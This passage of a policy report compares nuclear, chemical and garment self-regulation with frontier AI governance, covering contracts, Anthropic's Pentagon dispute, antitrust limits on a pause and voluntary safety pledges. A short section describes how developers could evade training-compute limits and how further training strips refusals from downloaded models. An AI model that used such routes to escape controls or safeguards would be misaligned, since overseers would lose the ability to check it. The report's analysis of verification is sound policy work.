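The National Commission treats the affair as the moment when utilities learned that INPO had power. That seems right but incomplete. INPO found the trouble early and its criticism helped to remove the management, but it had been criticizing the same management for two years without much effect. Its opinion became decisive once the reactors were off and the company needed federal permission to restart them. Peer pressure had much less effect on executives who no longer cared about getting a good grade than on those who did.

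### How much safer nuclear plants became

According to INPO, the typical plant of the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no emergency shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

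These improvements are large, but nobody knows how much INPO contributed to them. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists INPO as one cause among several, alongside a strong independent regulator and the utilities' own safety culture. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership had raised plants' operating performance by about 10 percent, so part of the extra output did not come from peer inspection.

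The system has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's evaluators and federal inspectors had been visiting the plant for years. INPO called the event a defining moment and had every American plant study it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little skepticism, and questions whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because they don't see the grades, so they can't check whether badly graded plants were the ones that later had trouble.

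### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with a program called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

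The association wrote ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes required companies to have certain programs but not to achieve particular results. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of its waste but could decide for itself how much, so a campaign to save office paper might have qualified. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's own board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

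Researchers could test this program, unlike INPO, because most chemical companies stayed out of it and federal law already required both members and non-members to report each plant's toxic releases. King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

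Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because poor performers could claim the same membership as good ones and so escape some of the pressure to improve.

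The study draws cautious conclusions from this gap between members and non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant under a method that controls for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their releases more thoroughly at the start. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner, but it only weakly supports the claim that the program made them dirtier.

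In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A company that expects difficulty cutting its pollution may join for the good publicity, which makes the program look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for influences that push a company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow, and Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, though nothing in Louisiana had changed.

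They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset almost four years of that decline. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. No version of the work found that members reduced pollution faster, but the draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases that were mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

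### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. In slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. They counted an accident as serious if it killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. The estimate is shaky because it passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, and a different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

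Their explanation is that companies make money from improving safety but often not from cutting pollution. A company that prevents an explosion saves on insurance and liability, and its workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Much of the work is getting managers to focus on safety, which costs little, and requiring the chief executive to sign an annual form may be enough. Cutting releases that the law permits means buying new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people who live downwind.

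This fits the model in the previous section, where a company buys a safeguard only if it bears enough of the harm. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what they already had reason to do. It had no measurable benefit for the neighbors, whose losses cost the companies very little. A similar code for AI developers might be good at preventing leaks of customers' data or failures that embarrass the company, but bad at preventing attacks on strangers.

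### What outside certification added

The obvious fix was independent checking, and in 2002 the association announced that it would replace the old codes with a management system and require independent certification of it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's spokesman responded to Lenox's findings by pointing to the new outside verification. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

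In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credited his research with Lenox with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Later studies have not found the improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no statistically significant effect.

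Vidovic and colleagues suggest two reasons for this in a 2013 draft. First, the auditors check that a company has a system for setting and tracking environmental goals, but they do not set a level of emissions that the company has to reach, so a plant can pass while polluting as much as before. Second, government rules required 13 percent of what Responsible Care asked for in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, so the program had less left to add. The first reason is more worrying for AI, because an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own procedures is in much the same position.

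The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 member facilities under outside audit. Without the same figures for non-members, readers cannot tell whether the program contributed to the fall.

### Clothing: a contract with unions

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered people back to work. Auditors hired on behalf of Western buyers had visited factories in the building to check labor conditions, but they did not assess whether the structure was sound.

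Within weeks a group of mostly European brands signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

The brands and unions wrote the agreement together and had equal numbers of votes on the committee that ran it, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year, in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh. The Accord used the money to hire its own engineers, who inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers and published the results with a repair schedule.

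Factory owners never signed the contract, so the brands that bought from them enforced it. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. An owner might have coped with losing one customer, but few could survive losing all of them at once. In return, the brands had to keep buying from Bangladesh at about the same volume for the first two years, where this was commercially viable. They also had to agree prices or other terms that let a factory afford its repairs. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and a factory that closed for repairs had to keep paying its staff for up to six months.

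If a union thought a brand was breaking these promises, it could complain to the committee and then take the brand to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the treaty that companies use for ordinary commercial disputes. The arbitration clause was the main reason several large American companies refused to join.

### Repairs and arbitrations

The engineers found more than 100,000 hazards, from locked exits to columns that could not safely carry the floors above them. When the first term ended in May 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85 percent of the problems found in the initial inspections. Most factories missed their original deadlines, often by years. The Accord cut off more than 100 suppliers that would not cooperate.

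In 2016 the unions brought two arbitration cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that two brands, whose names remain confidential, had failed to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time and had not helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead. Both brands settled within about four months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports workers in supply chains.

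That comes to about $13,000 per factory, when repairs could easily cost hundreds of thousands. The settlement mattered more as proof that the promise was enforceable, since a brand had paid people who were neither its customers nor its shareholders. But because both cases settled, no arbitrator decided what it means to make repairs "financially feasible", so brands could interpret the phrase in their own favor. Mark Anner, who studies labor relations, calculated in 2018 that the prices buyers paid for Bangladeshi clothing had fallen by 13 percent since the collapse.

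### The rival Alliance

Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies set up their own program in July 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also ran for five years, and it covered more than 600 factories. It too inspected buildings, published results and suspended factories that refused to make repairs. Its members owed it fees, but no union had signed the agreement, and workers could not take Walmart to arbitration over an unsafe factory.

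When the Alliance closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs, at least as good a figure as the Accord's. This seems to count against the view that enforceability made the difference, but the two programs were not independent. They agreed on a common technical standard based on Bangladesh's building code, many factories supplied members of both, and companies in the Alliance knew that critics would compare its results with the Accord's every few months. Nobody knows how the Alliance would have performed alone. It is also possible that in both programs factory owners made repairs mainly because they feared losing orders, and that arbitration mattered mainly for keeping brands committed after newspapers lost interest.

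Bangladesh's government, with help from the International Labour Organization, took responsibility for about 1,500 factories that supplied neither group. Repairs at these factories went much more slowly. They were smaller and poorer on average, so the comparison is rough, but they also had no large customer threatening to leave.

Independent studies suggest that factory conditions improved. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries before and after the Rana Plaza collapse, and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved by 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. Their method measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including new laws and press attention, so it cannot separate the effect of the Accord from that of the Alliance.

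Laura Boudreau (2024) ran a randomized experiment with the Alliance's companies in 84 factories. The companies pressed a randomly chosen group of suppliers to set up the safety committees of workers and managers that Bangladeshi law already required. More of those suppliers obeyed the law, and indicators of safety improved slightly, mainly at factories that were already well managed. She found no harm to wages or jobs. So even without a union contract, buyers can enforce a public rule that the state is too weak to enforce, although the gains here were small.

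In 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. The inspections had covered fire, wiring and structure but not boilers. The brands and unions later added boilers to the program.

### After the first term

The brands and unions signed a successor agreement in June 2017, and it took effect when the first term ended in May 2018. But Bangladeshi factory owners and officials wanted the foreign inspectors out, and a court ordered the Accord to close its office in the country. After long negotiations, a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners have as many seats on the council as brands and unions do, and critics worried that this gave owners a vote on how strictly their own factories would be inspected.

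The brands' own commitments continued under a separate agreement, the new International Accord, which took effect in September 2021 and kept binding arbitration. Its members extended the program to Pakistan from 2023 and renewed the accord that November for three years, with a further three to follow. The private contract lasted well beyond its first term, but its inspectors could not stay in Bangladesh once the courts there told them to leave.

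### What AI developers share with these industries

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Clothing brands | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies bound | 26 or 27 | About 160 in 1996 | More than 200 | A handful of possible members |
| Accepted measure of safety | Emergency shutdowns, radiation dose | Reported toxic releases, serious accidents | Fire, electrical and building codes | None for the gravest risks |
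| Outsider able to punish a company | Federal regulator, mutual insurer | None under the code itself | Unions, through arbitration | A few states, under narrow laws |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies. With so few, each can see what the others do, so shirking is hard to hide. King and Lenox give this as one reason why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. The other reasons they mention are that regulation had reduced competition between utilities and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could always punish a company that cheated.

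AI developers also share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring laws that bind all of them. But their reputations are less closely tied than those of the nuclear utilities were. Most people thought of nuclear power as one thing, whereas AI developers compete for customers and staff partly by presenting themselves as safer than their rivals. A company that expects to gain when a rival is disgraced has less reason to help that rival improve.

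Competition also makes peer inspection harder. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks in another's control room without learning much that would hurt its business, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn valuable secrets. The National Commission met the same objection in the oil industry, where companies feared that cooperation would expose their trade secrets and might break antitrust law. Exxon's chief executive added that his industry was always moving into new places with new technology, while nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a few known designs. Both points apply at least as strongly to AI. A permanent inspection staff, rather than one borrowed from other companies, would ease the problem of secrets but would lack the current experience that makes INPO's teams good.

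The lack of an agreed measure of safety is harder to overcome. An engineer can calculate how much weight a column will hold, and an arbitrator can tell whether a factory replaced the column by the scheduled date. An arbitrator would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had met a contract's requirement to "test adequately for dangerous capabilities." The experience with Responsible Care suggests that such rules tend to end up describing procedures, which auditors then certify. AI also has no equivalent of the toxic release reports, which covered every large plant whether or not its owner had joined the program. Until somebody collects comparable figures from all developers, nobody will be able to test an AI safety pledge the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care.

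The people at risk from AI also have no organization to sign a contract on their behalf. Garment workers already had unions with the lawyers and patience to pursue two brands through arbitration in The Hague. Patients at a hospital that a model might attack next year cannot yet know that they would be among those affected. A consumer group or public agency could sign for them, but developers would have to agree to give it the right to sue, and clothing brands granted unions that right only after more than a thousand deaths.

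The nuclear insurer is a poor substitute in this respect. It covers the utilities' own plants, while a separate federal law limits what operators owe for an accident. Its inspections and premiums still protect the neighbors, because an accident bad enough to hurt them would almost certainly wreck the reactor too. But an AI model could shut down a hospital without damaging its developer's data centers. A mutual insurer that covered only AI companies' own property would pay nothing in that case, so it would have no reason to charge a careless developer more. It would need to cover harm to outsiders from the start.

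## Contracts that bind AI companies today

Unions could enforce the Bangladesh Accord because they had signed it. Frontier developers also sign contracts with customers, cloud providers, investors and governments, and some of these contracts limit how a developer builds its models or how buyers use them.

Suppose a hospital pays for access to a model, and the developer promises not to train on patients' records. If the developer breaks the promise, the hospital can cancel, ask a judge to order the developer to stop, or sue for damages. Judges usually set damages at what the hospital itself lost, which may be very little even if the patients lost a lot. Developers also set usage policies that forbid customers to do certain things, and they can close the account of a customer they catch breaking the policy.

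The two sides can change any of these terms if both agree. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI's board had been responsible for deciding that, but the new terms require a panel of independent experts to verify the claim. This gave technical experts the deciding role, though they would be protecting Microsoft's commercial rights rather than the public.

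### People outside the deal

Someone who did not sign a contract usually cannot enforce it, even if its promises concern them. In 2009, a federal appeals court ruled against workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers who argued that Walmart had failed to enforce the code of labor standards in its supply contracts. The contracts allowed Walmart to inspect factories, but the court found that Walmart had not promised to do so. A usage policy that lets an AI developer suspend abusive customers has much the same form, so someone injured by an abusive customer could probably not sue the developer under that policy for failing to act.

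Lawyers can give outsiders more power in several ways, the simplest of which is to write third-party rights into the contract. American judges let an outsider sue if the signers meant to give that person an enforceable benefit. A 1999 English statute lets the signers identify outsiders by description, including people who do not yet exist. A developer could therefore promise a cloud provider that it would compensate any hospital its models attacked, and the hospital could sue on that promise. But many commercial contracts contain a standard clause denying rights to everyone except the signers.

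An arbitration clause sends disputes to private judges. Normally, only the parties that agreed to the clause can use it, but a standing offer to arbitrate can extend it to others. Governments make such offers in investment treaties, which let foreign investors bring claims even though they did not sign the treaty.

The party entitled to sue over a breach may have lost little, so the signers can agree in advance on the sum owed, called liquidated damages. But judges refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of that party's loss, which limits the use of liquidated damages to protect people outside the contract.

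A developer can set aside money for victims by giving it to a trustee, who must spend it on the people the trust describes. BP agreed to put $20 billion into such a fund after its 2010 oil spill, under heavy pressure from the White House. A developer could fund a trust before an accident, which would also reduce the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay all the damages it owes.

A public official can also negotiate for outsiders. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure its business. One condition allowed a safety committee of its nonprofit parent to halt the release of a model. The officials had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Most other developers have no such history, and nobody can make them include any of these devices in a contract.

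### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over an AI contract concerns what the American military may do with Claude, Anthropic's model. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained to the podcast host Yascha Mounk how the dispute began. Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a contract in June 2024 for the use of Claude in classified work. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept essentially the same restrictions.

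Judge Rita Lin described the July 2025 agreement in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It was worth up to $200 million over two years. The department mostly reached Claude through partner companies, which had accepted a special usage policy. That policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that find and kill people without human intervention.

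In the fall of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do. Ball explained the second point. The government needs a warrant to wiretap somebody, but it can often buy personal data from commercial brokers, and analyzing that data does not legally count as surveillance. Until recently, the cost of human analysts protected most people. AI agents remove that cost, so a lawful use can still amount to what most people would call mass surveillance.

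The department's objection was about control. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, called this sort of arrangement "a private veto over lawful operations" and argued that accountable officials should set the terms of war. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

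On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in early March.

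### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the department had relied on two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts. Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

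| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, exclusion under one procurement law | Exclusion under a second procurement law |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
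| Procedure | Unfair, with no chance to respond beforehand | Fair, with prompt notice and a chance to contest |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the department, two votes to one |

The different statutes explain part of the split, but the judges also read the same events differently. Lin pointed out that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and praised Claude, but acted only after the dispute became public. The appeals court answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and had even received the $200 million agreement. The majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual," according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

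On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

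### Bargaining power

The two clauses survived a change of president and an expansion of the contract because the buyer accepted them. When the buyer changed its mind, contract law gave Anthropic little help, because a customer may generally take its business elsewhere. Lin stressed that the department was free to do so. Anthropic based its claims on the Constitution and federal statutes, which protected it in California.

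An ordinary customer could have threatened Anthropic only with the loss of its own business, while the government could also scare away other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Lin described the measures as an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power." The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a private customer, such as a bank, disliked a usage policy. But governments are likely to buy AI for many of its most dangerous uses.

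Anthropic had some power too, because the government wanted its models. On March 4, after the formal exclusion, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

Competition weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In January, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI's terms were. Regardless of those terms, a clause in Anthropic's contract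 could limit only what the department did with Claude, and the department could still turn to another company's model for the same purpose.

Anthropic also had to trust the department to follow the clauses. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the department had used Claude for mass surveillance. Nor could it alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The D.C. Circuit put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude than on the clauses, because those restrictions had stopped some government users' tasks. Lin found that in one such incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

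The Americans protected by the surveillance clause had no part in any of this. They could not have sued to enforce the clause, and Anthropic and the department could have deleted it without telling them.

### What contracts do better than statutes

Even so, the surveillance clause restricted something that, according to Ball, existing law allowed. Congress had not acted, but two parties who disagreed about a great deal had put a limit in writing and kept it for well over a year.

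The policy was also more detailed than a statute would probably have been. It permitted some military uses and barred others, and Anthropic based its position on tests of where Claude failed, which are an example of the local knowledge Hayek described. Contracts are quicker to revise as well. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts for three months and nearly finished, whereas California's legislature must pass a new law to change the computing threshold in SB 53.

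Another advantage of contracts is that both sides consent to them. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and if the department had accepted, each side could have left without being forced into anything. A contract can also bind companies in different countries. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 treaty on enforcing arbitration awards, so a developer in California and one in France could hold each other to a promise that neither country's legislature required.

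Ball thinks even clever people usually guess wrong about the future, so he would base AI policy on markets and liability and add narrow laws once particular harms appear. That approach, like liability itself, works much better for frequent, modest harms than for an engineered pathogen.

### Could developers agree to slow down?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If these four rivals want a slowdown, a contract seems the obvious way to get it, because each could stop worrying that the others would race ahead.

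AI companies that wanted to agree by contract to slow down would first have to say what "slow down" means. A judge or arbitrator could enforce a promise not to begin a training run above a stated size before a stated date, but not a promise to be more careful.

A promise that specific raises a problem under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges normally condemn a plain agreement among competitors to produce less without considering its justification. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a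 total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

Courts also refuse to enforce an illegal restraint. A developer that broke the pause could therefore argue that the pause was unlawful, and might well win. The companies would risk prosecution and lawsuits for signing a contract that did not bind them.

Agreements to share safety tests or report incidents to one another are easier to defend, because judges weigh their benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to hold back any model that fails a common test falls in between. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers or foreign governments from suing.

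The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, offers stronger protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the president would have to support a slowdown, and in September 2026 Trump was calling warnings about AI "hoaxes."

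The companies announced more modest steps that month. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Two weeks later, all four companies whose leaders had backed a slowdown joined the White House accord. The talks led Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, to accuse the big American labs of forming a "cartel." Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors deciding who writes them.

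### Catching a company that cheats

A legal pause would still need inspectors with something to measure. The obvious candidate is the computing used in training, but signers could obey a limit on it and keep advancing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under such a limit. Three involve reusing or enlarging existing models. The fourth is to use more computing when the model answers, for example by having it reason longer or try many times. Ansari suggests that this might let a system match one trained with 100 times as much computing.

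Ansari therefore rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, and 15 of the methods already have some commercial technology behind them. But that technology is reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. A developer tempted to cheat its rivals is unlikely to cooperate.

The payment owed for cheating would also have to be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could earn an extra $10 billion by secretly breaking the pause, and that inspectors had a one in four chance of catching it. The payment would have to exceed $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Some signers could not pay that much, and a judge might reject it as a punishment unless the other signers stood to lose a comparable amount. Better inspection would help more than a larger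 payment. With a 90 percent chance of detection, a little over $11 billion would be enough.

Companies that did not sign could keep training and take the signers' customers. Signers would probably insist on an exit clause that released them once an outsider caught up. The pause would then last only as long as their lead, so it might allow several months for safety work but could not delay the technology for long.

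### Models that anyone can download

Contracts can reach some people who never deal directly with a developer, but only through a company between the two. Anthropic's limits reached the Pentagon through partner companies, and a cloud provider can pass a developer's terms on to its own customers. Ansari discusses proposals to have cloud providers check customers' identities, keep records and cut off those who break the rules.

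Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers has no such company to deal with. The developer can attach a license but will rarely learn that a stranger has broken it, and a person who gets a copy from a friend may never have accepted the terms. Further training can also remove the refusals the developer built in. Checks outside the model, such as identity checks on accounts, can survive that training, but only where people use the model through a platform that carries them out. Even on a commercial system, Ansari found no control that was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

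Statutes too are hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model, since police cannot search every computer. But a legislature can forbid every developer within its jurisdiction to release a dangerous model for download. Developers could achieve the same by contract only if everyone able to build such a model signed.

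## Pledges to the White House and companies' own safety rules

A company can usually withdraw a voluntary commitment on its own, whereas changing a contract requires both sides to agree. Governments have still collected voluntary commitments from AI developers since 2023, because a president or minister can get one without a legislative vote.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

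The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous behavior by attacking them, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers set during training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, publish what their models could and could not do, and build tools for marking AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

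The White House pledges had no deadlines and no inspector. An outsider can check whether a company has a program for reporting flaws, but almost any large AI lab could claim to be researching risks to society. The pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, which a smaller signer might never build. The companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulation covered much the same issues.

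In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched public documents for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent. The seven original signers averaged 69 percent, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, and Apple, the remaining company, scored 13 percent.

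Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent and a zero for 11 companies. The study measured how much of each promise an outsider could confirm, which is sensible when a bad reputation is the only penalty for breaking it. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing would therefore get the same zero as one that did nothing, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. OpenAI's 83 percent also partly reflects how much it published. For most of the signers, outsiders could not tell whether a criminal gang or a foreign government could steal a model.

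The scores also can't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI, for example, had hired more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it for the severe risks it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

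In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signers. By that count, eight of the 20 signers still had no qualifying framework ten months after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit but did not finish it until August.

It was easier to check whether the signers had published a framework than whether they had kept their promise to be open about how they tested their models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the matter ended there because nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

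### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any government asked for one. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, a model that reached a more dangerous level needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if it could not supply them in time. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

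In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model would give useful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological weapon. No American law required this. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had relaxed the security standard for that level, which no longer required it to stop certain employees with wide access from stealing the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out the timing.

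On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

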